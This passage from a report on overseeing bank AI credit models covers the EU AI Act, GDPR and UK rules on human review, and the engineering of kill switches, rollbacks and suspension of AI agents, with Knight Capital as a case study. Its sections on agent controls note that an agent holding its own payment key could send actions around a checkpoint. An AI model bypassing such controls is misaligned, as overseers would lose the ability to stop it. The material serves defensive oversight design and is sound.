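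**Clause (c)** covers interpreting the output correctly. The electrician's 4% score covers one year, but her loan runs for five. An underwriter who reads the score as the risk over the whole loan will underestimate that risk.

Under clause (d), overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", or decide not to use the system at all. A bank rule that forbids overrides below a certain score is hard to reconcile with this requirement, as is a screen on which the only button is "approve". Reversal goes further than an override at sign-off, because it can mean undoing a decision that has already taken effect.

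Under clause (e) of Article 14, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a stop button "or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. This is the AI Act's nearest equivalent to a kill switch. Article 14 lists it separately from the power to override, whereas the RBI's draft left a loophole by joining the two with "or". A European provider that wanted to leave out a stop function would therefore have to argue that it was inappropriate or disproportionate for its system.

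The Act does not define a safe state. The idea suits a machine that stops moving, but stopping a scoring model can be unsafe. For example, if the pricing software reads an empty score field as zero, the bank may start refusing every applicant. A sensible reading for a credit model is that no new decision takes effect until a fallback has taken over. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust, but doesn't require them. The Act also sets no time limit for the halt.

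### What falls to the provider and what falls to the bank

A bank that buys a scoring system is its deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer. The deployer's main duties are in Article 26.

| Matter | Provider | Bank as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| People who oversee | Designs the system and its instructions so that they can do what Article 14 lists | Chooses people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and supports them |
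| Stopping | Supplies a stop button or similar procedure | Suspends use when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tells the provider and the authority |
| Records | Makes the system log events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, with its other regulatory records |
| Before first use | Assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Assesses the effect on fundamental rights, and describes how human oversight will work |

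The duty to suspend is firmer than anything in the Indian, Singaporean or American guidance. Under Article 26(5), a bank that has reason to think the system may present such a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and report the risk without undue delay. But the duty may not cover every fault that harms customers. A model that refuses women more often than equally creditworthy men clearly threatens a fundamental right. A transaction feed that overstates people's incomes also harms them, but it is less clear which right it breaches. A bank that waited for Article 26(5) to apply might let that feed run for weeks.

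The Act deems financial institutions to meet the duty to monitor a system if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so a bank doesn't have to run two monitoring systems. This concession refers to the "monitoring obligation", so on a natural reading the duty to suspend still applies. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since both duties are in the same subparagraph, but relying on that argument would be a serious risk for a bank. Its national financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act against it, and fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

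### Whether anyone can enforce "awareness"

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the clause on automation bias will be easy to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so to show that an underwriter lacked it, a regulator would probably try to show that bias had affected her work. A single wrong decision can't establish that, because she may have weighed the evidence and still got it wrong. Psychologists normally detect the bias through experiments that cover many decisions, and restaging a bank's review process after the event would be slow and expensive.

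The regulator would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example to show how hard this can be. A provider's fairness threshold requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test, but the two groups differ by only one person. An overseer who decides that the selection was fair may be biased towards the machine or may be right.

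Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act puts the duty in the wrong place. Only the provider has an express duty about automation bias, but the bank controls many of the causes, such as workload and how far staff answer for outcomes. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a manager from handing each underwriter 80 files an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, and discharge it with a paragraph in the instructions.

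There are good replies to much of this, some of them from Laux and Ruschemeier. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nobody's behaviour falls short. They also argue that the training and support a bank owes its overseers under Article 26(2) should cover automation bias, since the legislators thought it important enough to name. An expert could give evidence about the conditions of the work without knowing what any overseer was thinking, by looking at what the staff had learned about the bias and at the time stamps on their decisions, where a rate of eighty approvals in an hour would be hard to defend.

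The right answer is also easier to establish in lending than in the hiring example. Whether an applicant earns £2,600 or £3,500 a month is a fact that a tax return will show. Fairness between groups is as contestable in credit as anywhere else, but many of the errors an underwriter should catch are not about fairness. A supervisor could also avoid having to prove bias in a past case by asking the bank to show that its reviewers catch known errors. The clause therefore looks weak as grounds for a fine over one bad loan, but more useful as grounds for an inspection.

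Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the measures keep up with the evidence. The delay in producing those standards was one reason for the postponement.

### The European Banking Authority on human checks

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for banks in the EU, reported in November 2025 that it found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking law. In a later interview, reported in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said that humans should check the results when a bank uses AI for credit assessments. She wanted these checks at numerous points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end.

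The electrician's loan shows why it matters where in the process the check happens. A person who compares her recorded income with her bank statements before the model scores her looks directly at the faulty figure. The underwriter at the end sees a favourable score and a green recommendation, several steps after the faulty figure was recorded.

Merkeviciute's colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks already automate fraud detection and identity checks to a high degree, but need to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". This is compatible with Merkeviciute's statement if the EBA expects closer checking of credit than of fraud alerts, although she did not say whether a person should check every credit result or only a sample. Neither official announced a rule, but their remarks are a fair guide to what inspectors may ask, because the Business Times reports that the EBA has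 been meeting national authorities about human oversight and wants them to have playbooks for the risks of AI.

### The customer's right to a human decision

Data protection law has regulated automated decisions for much longer. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The legislators gave the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. If the bank relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

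Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, a bank could try to avoid it by having a person sign each one. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If staff routinely apply the automated result without any actual influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

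The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and the bureau wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bureau would owe people no explanation and the bank would be unable to give them one.

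Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank and its supplier could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with staff fully aware of automation bias, and still be taking automated decisions under the GDPR. On their reading of SCHUFA, whether a decision is automated depends on how decisively the score shaped it, even if the person making the final decision had real power to depart from the score. This test is demanding for a lender with a good model, because a careful underwriter will nearly always follow its score. It is uncertain how much independent checking she would have to do before she no longer "draws strongly" on it.

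It is also unsettled how far SCHUFA applies to a score that a bank calculates for itself. The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. That gap does not arise when the bank does both, so it is more natural to apply Article 22 to the bank's decision and ask whether the human involvement was real.

The Court ruled on the right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims that the explanation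 would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

An explanation of this sort can help applicants find some errors that would otherwise be left to the reviewer. An applicant who never had a car loan can spot the mistake when he learns that he was refused because of a car loan default. The explanation is less useful to the electrician, who got her loan and so has little reason to ask how the bank assessed her income.

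The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive makes the human signature less important. Under Article 18, which applies from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis of the decision. She can ask for an explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

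### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one on AI. One change would allow companies to treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, a point on which lawyers disagree under the current law. Banks would then find it easier to justify automatic decisions on small loans, but customers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

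The regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 did not enact this proposal. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, it amended the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery. The amended AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific exceptions. Article 22 and the case law on it therefore stay as they are unless the European Parliament and the member states agree on the second Omnibus.

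### The British test of meaningful involvement

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Since a credit score is a profile, a lender that relies heavily on one has more to prove. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

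British law defines the test more clearly than EU law does, but is more permissive about decisions that meet it. A bank no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, required by law or based on explicit consent, unless the decision relies on specially protected data, such as health records. But it must tell customers about significant automated decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

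The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, revised its guidance on AI and data protection in 2023. Under this guidance, real human involvement means that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the system. The ICO warned that automation bias can make a review meaningless. It put the guidance under review after the 2025 Act, so a bank should check for a newer version before building a process around it.

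### A clerk who approves every refusal

Suppose a credit bureau has mixed up an applicant's record with that of a man who defaulted on a car loan. The model proposes a refusal, and the file goes to a clerk who can override it. For a year, the clerk has approved every refusal the model has proposed, usually within 20 seconds. He approves this one too, without opening the bureau's letter admitting the mistake.

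Under the AI Act, the scoring system is high-risk whether or not the refusal counts as a human decision. From December 2027, if the Act covers this system, the bank would have to show that it had given the clerk the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. His record of agreement doesn't prove a breach, since the model could have been right every time until now. The 20 seconds are much stronger evidence. If the bank's targets allowed no more time than that, the bank has probably broken Article 26(2). If he had plenty of time and good training and still didn't look, the case against the bank is weaker, though it would have to explain why nobody noticed for a year.

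Under the GDPR, this is very probably not a human decision, because the clerk routinely applies the model's result and has no actual influence on it, as the 2018 guidelines describe. If the score came from a credit bureau, SCHUFA supports the same conclusion on different grounds, because a lender that follows every proposed refusal draws strongly on the score. The refusal can still be lawful, but the bank must be able to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 and must offer the applicant a real review. A bank that believed the clerk's signature took the decision outside Article 22 probably hasn't done either.

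In Britain, the refusal would also very probably count as solely automated, because signing a decision without looking at the case is not meaningful involvement. The bank could lawfully have automated the decision, so its breach would be the failure to provide safeguards. The applicant should have been able to contest the refusal and have a person reconsider it. If his request goes back to the same clerk, who again spends 20 seconds on it, the bank has still not given him human intervention in any useful sense.

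If the clerk instead reads each file, compares it with the score and agrees for his own reasons, his refusals would be human decisions under the British test and the EU's 2018 guidelines, even if he agreed with the model every time. A bureau's score might still be an automated decision under SCHUFA. The sign-off log looks the same for both clerks, so the bank will need other evidence of how they work.

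## Building the means to override, suspend and shut down a model

The EU AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for a high-risk credit model, and the RBI wants kill switches, but both leave the engineering to the companies that build and use the models. Switching off the computer that runs a model is simple. Most of the work is finding every place where the bank uses the model's output and making sure something sensible happens there when the output stops.

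### Tracing where the output goes

Suppose a bank's personal-loan score feeds the loan decision, the interest rate, the pre-approved offers in the bank's app and a spreadsheet that the collections team downloads weekly. The developers know about the decision and the interest rate because they built those connections. Another team added the app offers later, and nobody told the developers about the spreadsheet. If the bank suspends the model for loan decisions alone, customers will still receive offers in the app based on faulty scores.

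An engineer therefore starts with an inventory. Mondaq lists what an AI register should record under the consultation version of Singapore's guidelines, including each model's purpose, data, dependencies, validation status and lifecycle stage. Dependencies matter most for a shutdown. For each one, the engineer needs to know whether the receiving system requests a new score each time or stores a copy, how long it keeps the copy, and what it does if the score is blank. Staff forget connections when they fill in forms, so it helps to check the inventory against the scoring system's records of which programs requested a score over the past year. Those records won't show the spreadsheet if staff download it from a database of stored scores, so the engineer also has to trace who reads that database.

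MAS and its industry consortium published the AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook on 20 March 2026 as part of the MAS-led Project MindForge. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), the handbook's four sections cover oversight, risk management (including the inventory), controls throughout a system's life, and the skills and infrastructure that these need. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes 17 broad recommendations, each with practices institutions can adapt to their size and use of AI. The handbook isn't binding, but the consortium will update it to reflect what MAS expects, so inspectors may well ask about it.

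The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) describes case studies published with the handbook, including one on DBS, a Singaporean bank that tracks all its AI models in a central repository throughout their lifecycles. Engineers can use such a repository to see which models exist, but to stop one safely they also need a map of the connections between them.

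### A switch between the model and the decision

If engineers turn off the server that runs a model, every program that relies on it receives an error. How each program responds depends on its code. One may keep requesting a score until it slows down the rest of the system, while another may use last month's score without alerting staff.

A bank has more control if each score passes through a switch point, a small program between the model and the decision. The switch point checks whether the bank currently allows that version of the model for that product and customer. If so, the score goes to the lending rules; otherwise, the switch point sends the application to the fallback and records why. The bank can then suspend the model by changing an entry in a table of permissions, which takes seconds and needs no new code.

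The switch point has to run separately from the model, so that a frozen or faulty model can't prevent its own suspension. It should also check the permission every time a program uses a score, since a check made only when the program starts would miss any later suspension.

Engineers must also decide what the switch point does when it can't read the permissions. It can hold a loan application until someone fixes the problem, but a customer paying by card at the till can't wait that long, so the bank has to choose beforehand whether to let card payments through without a fraud score or refuse them. One compromise is to let small payments through under fixed rules and refuse large ones.

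Banks can add switches elsewhere in the chain. Petronella Technology Group's *From Table Stakes to Tabletop* recommends several layers of switches, on the grounds that an early switch requires less knowledge of the fault and a late one allows a more precise stop. This is a vendor's rule of thumb with no data behind it, but it fits the electrician's bank. Cutting off the faulty transaction feed would protect every model that uses it before anyone knew which were affected, but it would also take the feed away from models that had been using it without trouble.

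### Four grades of stop

A switch point lets a bank stop only as much as the fault requires. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a bank that has prepared each stop. Without preparation, the middle two stops could take days or weeks.

| Grade | How fast it acts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| One case (an override) | As soon as a reviewer opens the file | The model, for every other applicant |
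| One product or customer group | Seconds | The model, for everyone outside the group |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes | Automatic scoring, by the older version |
| The whole model | Seconds | Lending through the fallback, and any copies of old scores |

An override costs the bank less than suspending or shutting down the model, and the person making it can consider facts the model never had. It can still fail after the decision if other systems keep using the model's score. For example, an underwriter declines the electrician's loan because her real income is £2,600 a month, but the old score stays in her customer record, and a week later the app uses it to offer her a credit card. The override therefore has to block the stored score as well as the loan, and the nightly data update must not restore that score.

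Suspending the model for one product or customer group protects those people while everyone else gets the normal service. This works if the bank can identify the group from data it trusts. With the faulty transaction feed, the customers at risk are those who move money between their own accounts, and the bank may have no reliable way to identify them. A manager who has heard about the electrician might suspend the model for self-employed applicants, but that would leave salaried customers who also move money between their accounts unprotected. Until the bank knows which customers a fault affects, a wider stop is safer. The bank should also check who is in the group, because sending mostly older or foreign-born applicants to a slower or stricter fallback could be discriminatory.

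Suspending the whole model requires no diagnosis, so it is the natural choice for a serious fault that nobody yet understands. But every application then goes to the fallback at once, so the bank needs one that can handle the full volume. Suspension also doesn't affect any route that bypasses the switch point, such as the Monday spreadsheet.

A rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of a model, keeps decisions fast and automatic. It can fix a fault introduced by a new version, but not a broken data feed that both versions use. Rollbacks are easier with models that don't learn while in use, like those of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops, because the earlier version hasn't changed. If a model keeps learning, the bank has no fixed version to return to unless it has saved copies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's technical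 standard for AI, recommends planning the rollback in advance so that it doesn't corrupt data, and checking that a system is stable before directing work to it.

### How a rollback worsened Knight Capital's losses

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions. The software did not use AI, but the case shows how a rollback can go wrong. The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

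Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them out. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

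When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag triggered Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Flagged orders kept arriving, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

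The staff had brought back the old program while the flag kept its new meaning. A bank could make the same mistake with a credit model. Suppose the old version takes annual income from a field that the bank changed to monthly income when it introduced the new version. If engineers restore only the old version, it will treat the electrician's £2,600 a month as £2,600 a year and refuse her and nearly every other applicant. The bank should store the model, its data feeds and its settings as one package and restore them together. Before sending live applications to the restored version, it should run the package on last week's applications and compare the results with those from when that version was last in use.

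Knight could have limited its losses by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the fault. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect it. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't linked to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display limits. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

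Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, far less than its trading loss.

### What trading firms must be able to stop

EU law requires trading firms to have "kill functionality". Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues where it trades. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

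In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms they could combine several switches and procedures instead of connecting one button to every system, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. For example, in the trading software described in CQG's manual *Emergency Controls*, the user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm after confirming the action.

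This power would not have been enough to save Knight, because cancelling an order doesn't stop a faulty router from sending the next one. The EU regulation also calls for controls before an order goes out, live alerts, and checks afterwards. A bank that copied only the cancel button could withdraw today's loan offers, but the model would go on producing new ones.

Banks can still borrow much from Article 12, particularly the idea that one decision should apply to many systems. But stopping a loan has different effects from stopping a trade. A firm that withdraws an unexecuted order usually just misses a trade, while a bank that halts a loan application leaves a person waiting, perhaps after they have paid a deposit on a van. Mistakes are also harder to reverse in lending. A trading firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, at a loss if necessary, but a bank can't normally take back a loan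 because its own model was wrong. An applicant it wrongly refused may already have borrowed elsewhere.

Trading venues can also stop trading firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member can't do so itself, and to cancel or revoke completed trades after certain malfunctions of the venue's own systems. Bank lending has no comparable institution between the bank and its borrowers.

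Lenders, however, have more time. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, whereas a bank that decides a few hundred loans a day can take an hour to work out which customers a fault affects. Card fraud models are closer to trading in speed, but if a bank suspends one, payments continue without a fraud score unless the bank has arranged an alternative.

### Applications in progress and stored scores

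When the bank suspends its loan model, the electrician's application could be at any stage. If she has no score yet, the application can go straight to the fallback. If she has a score but no decision, the bank should discard the score and restart the assessment. If the bank has approved the loan but not told her, it can hold the letter, provided someone has connected the suspension to the system that sends letters. Once she has received an offer, the bank's lawyers need to decide whether the terms and local law allow the bank to withdraw the offer. If the money is in her account, suspending the model won't reverse the payment, and a person has to contact her.

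During routine maintenance, engineers usually let a server finish the requests it has already started before taking it out of use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* recommends this practice, known as "instance draining". It avoids interruptions when the model is sound, but in an emergency it would let the last faulty scores through. A kill switch should therefore hold unfinished applications instead of completing them.

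Stored scores are easier to overlook. Suppose a bank calculates scores for 400,000 existing customers at the start of each month and uses them for pre-approved loans. If it suspends the model on the 10th, the app can go on offering loans based on those scores for another three weeks. The bank should store each score with the model version, the date of the data and an expiry date. The app must also check with the switch point that a score may be used before using it.

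Models that rely on the suspended score need their own instructions. A pricing model might wait, use the fallback's score or switch to a standard rate. The fallback's score may be on a different scale. An older scorecard might give the electrician 620 points, where the newer model gave her a 4% chance of falling seriously behind. A pricing model that reads 620 as a percentage will produce a meaningless result, or an error if it checks its inputs. The bank therefore needs a tested conversion between the two scales before it has to use the fallback.

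Faulty scores can also cause trouble long after the shutdown. If the bank uses this year's decisions to build next year's model, the new model will learn the same mistakes. Marking the affected records during the suspension is much easier than finding them a year later.

### Access, records and restarting

The bank has to decide who can operate the switch, and those people need access that works at night and when the bank's normal login system fails. Hogan Lovells reports that MAS proposed role-based access to AI components, which gives people rights according to their job. For a kill switch, it makes sense to let one authorised person suspend a model but require two to restore it, because a mistaken suspension is usually easier to repair than a mistaken restart. Like the trading software, the switch should show what it is about to stop and ask for confirmation, so that an operator who means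 to suspend one product would notice if 3,000 mortgage applications were about to stop as well.

Good records let the bank find the customers affected by a fault. At Knight, the account with the growing position also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. A bank would face the same difficulty if its loan records showed only "approved" and a date. Each record should show which model version and data feed produced the score, whether the decision came from the model, a person or the fallback, and what the switch permitted at the time. The bank should also record who ordered a suspension, when, for which products and why.

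Restarting a model needs as much care as stopping it. After repairing the fault, engineers can first run the model in the background, scoring new applications while the fallback continues to make the decisions. If the scores look right, they can send it a small share of applications, then gradually more. *Statement 36* suggests directing traffic between old and new systems like this, partly so that a newly installed system isn't overwhelmed. Overload is a danger after a suspension because the bank may have thousands of held applications to process. Before the restart, someone also has to clear the stored scores from the faulty period, or the app will start using them again as soon as the permission is restored.

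### Models from outside suppliers

A bank can always stop using a supplier's model, but doing so may also stop the service that depends on it. How much the bank can do without the supplier's help depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | What the bank can do alone | What needs the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs on the bank's computers | Block the output, stop the program, restore a version it has kept | Repairing the model |
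| The bank sends data to the supplier and receives a score | Stop sending data and ignore the scores | Returning to an earlier version, deleting stored data |
| The supplier's lending platform contains the model and makes the decision | Stop taking applications through the platform | Suspending the model while the platform keeps working |

The last arrangement is the most dangerous because the bank has no switch point of its own, so it must either close the product to everybody or leave the faulty model running. A bank choosing such a platform should insist on a setting that sends every application to the bank's own staff, and should test that setting before signing the contract.

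The contract then has to provide whatever the bank can't do by itself. Express Computer's *RBI's draft guidelines push banks toward AI kill switches and board oversight* (2026) advises Indian banks to secure audit rights and exit strategies. These help with inspections and with leaving a supplier, but the bank needs more specific terms to handle a fault on a Saturday night. It needs the right to suspend the service at once without a penalty, a contact who answers at any hour, and a deadline for restoring the previous version. It also needs advance notice of changes and a version number with every score. Otherwise, a supplier could update the model overnight, and the bank would see its approvals rise without knowing why.

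The RBI chose not to prescribe a standard for such contracts. According to Mint, if a supplier doesn't disclose enough information, the institution must identify the resulting risks and find ways to reduce them. MAS's approach is similar. Institutions should get sufficient assurance from suppliers and add compensating controls where it falls short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). A small bank may have little power to change a large technology company's standard contract, so its best compensating control is a switch point on its own side, which requires no outside consent.

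Suppliers can also fail altogether. *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, from the British government's CDDO, expects public bodies to have a fallback in case an AI supplier fails, to have criteria for a rollback, and to have rehearsed both. A bank could rehearse by blocking its connection to the supplier for an hour on a quiet morning, which would show whether the fallback relied on the same supplier.

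### AI agents

A suspended AI agent may leave behind a payment due at midnight, a half-finished account transfer and a task it has already passed to another agent. The scores left by a suspended credit model, by contrast, have no effect until a program or a person uses them.

The quickest way to prevent an agent from starting anything new is to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. If the agent uses an employee's login instead of its own, the bank has to lock out the employee as well. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covers agents more generally, and the software company LatticeFlow AI lists controls for such agents that would make revocation easier. Under these controls, each agent has a unique identity tied to a person, department or supervising agent,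 and a central system tracks its permissions, which expire and can't be transferred. If agents could share permissions, a second agent might continue the work after the bank had stopped the first. Engineers should also check how long a login lasts, because some systems ask for credentials only at the start of a session.

Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't necessarily cancel the actions it has already queued. A payment system that has accepted an instruction for midnight may carry it out even if the agent no longer has access. Every queued action therefore needs a label showing which agent created it, so that staff can find and hold all of that agent's actions. Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU standard on algorithmic trading, requires much the same for trading orders.

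The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), financial institutions and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026, a framework for checking each action by an AI agent before it happens. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains how it works. A structured record sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint confirms that the agent is on the institution's register, then compares the action with a rulebook drawn from sources such as regulation, internal policy and the customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" then denies the action, escalates it, executes it automatically or observes it. The system records each decision in a log that accepts only additions and reveals tampering. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) compares this to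 having a second person approve a payment, with code in that person's place.

The SAFR checkpoint resembles a switch point, and a bank could use it for graded stops. The bank could send payments above £500 to a person by changing the rulebook, deny one type of action, or mark the agent as suspended on the register so that every action fails the identity check. These changes may be hard to make quickly. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB recounts asking a senior banker whether a bank could change what an agent may do from one moment to the next. The banker replied that it was a difficult question that needed more analysis. Sending everything to staff is also expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent.

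A checkpoint can only stop actions that pass through it. If the agent holds a key to the payment system, a fault or an attacker could send payments around the checkpoint, so the bank should give that key to the checkpoint alone. Checking actions one at a time can also miss a harmful pattern, such as 300 payments to the same supplier that are each within the limit. Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. An equivalent control for agents would compare the number and value of payments with the invoices they settle.

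Banks don't have to adopt SAFR. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Fintech News Singapore reported in August that MAS had not committed to making it mandatory. Charltons Quantum advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore became supervisory expectations. That seems prudent, though MAS's consultation on agents in 2027 could have a different result. Firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management, and preparing client materials. Fintech News Singapore says agents may also approve credit applications, but that isn't one of these three uses.

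There is little public evidence of how well agent shutdowns work. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed controls including kill switches, individual agent identifiers and dual authorisation of transactions. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* points out that none of the board's case studies shows anyone using a kill switch, even in a test. Certavixx was promoting its own approach to assurance, but the gap it identifies is serious.

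Completed actions are the hardest to deal with. If an agent changed a customer's address, the bank can restore the old one from its records. If the agent sent money to another bank, staff can ask for it back, but the recipient may have spent it. If it quoted the wrong interest rate in an e-mail, the bank can only send a correction. Before allowing an agent to take a type of action, the bank should write down how to reverse it and who would do so. If the action cannot be reversed, a person should approve it first.

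Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm. For example, an agent moving a customer's direct debits to a new account may have cancelled the old ones but not yet set up the new ones. If the bank revokes the agent's credentials then, the customer's rent may go unpaid. Staff need a list of the agent's unfinished tasks, with the last completed step of each, so that they can finish or reverse them by hand.

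If the bank decides to deactivate the agent permanently, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* recommends shutting down its processes, decommissioning its memory and removing or repurposing its tools, logs and other resources. The bank should first copy the memory and logs to a secure archive. They may be the only record of why the agent made a payment, and investigators will need them to find the other customers the agent affected.

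## Deciding when to stop a model and keeping the service running

Once a bank has a switch between the model and its decisions, it can suspend the model in seconds. But noticing the fault, judging how serious it is and finding someone with the authority to act can take hours or days, while customers keep receiving wrong decisions. A bank can shorten this delay by deciding in advance which conditions, called triggers, require someone to consider or carry out a suspension, and who may stop the model without asking anyone else. It also prepares a fallback, rehearses the changeover, and decides who will tell customers and the supervisor and who can approve the restart.

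In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports that 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators.

Wolters Kluwer (2026) asked each respondent to pick one weakest area, so its figures don't show how many banks lack kill switches or failure reporting. Someone whose bank had a well-tested kill switch still had to pick something, and someone whose bank had none may have picked reporting. The figures also count individuals, not banks. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, in American Banker, misreads the results in its headline. Wolters Kluwer's press release made a similar mistake when it described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance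 software and services, so it has a commercial interest in banks feeling unprepared. The FT Longitude survey asked a more useful question and found that 42% of banks had no defined kill switch, though a vendor helped run that survey too.

### How quickly an alarm can detect a fault

A hypothetical lender receives 200 applications an hour, ten hours a day, and normally approves 60% of them. When it opens at 8 a.m. one day, a data fault starts to overstate some applicants' incomes, much as the faulty transaction feed did for the electrician. The approval rate rises to 66%, so the lender approves 132 people an hour instead of 120. The extra 12 should have been refused.

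The lender can't sound an alarm every time approvals go above 60%, because the rate varies by chance from hour to hour. The standard error measures this variation. For an approval rate it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the normal rate and n is the number of applications. For one hour it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the lender sets its alarm at three standard errors, a common choice, approvals would have to rise by about 10.4 points in an hour to set it off, and this fault raises them by only six.

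A longer window contains more applications, so chance matters less and the alarm can respond to a smaller rise. But the lender has to wait longer for the window to fill.

| Window | Rise needed for an alarm | Chance of catching this fault in the first full window | Wrong approvals by then | False alarms due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.4 points | About 10% | 12 | One every 70 or so working days |
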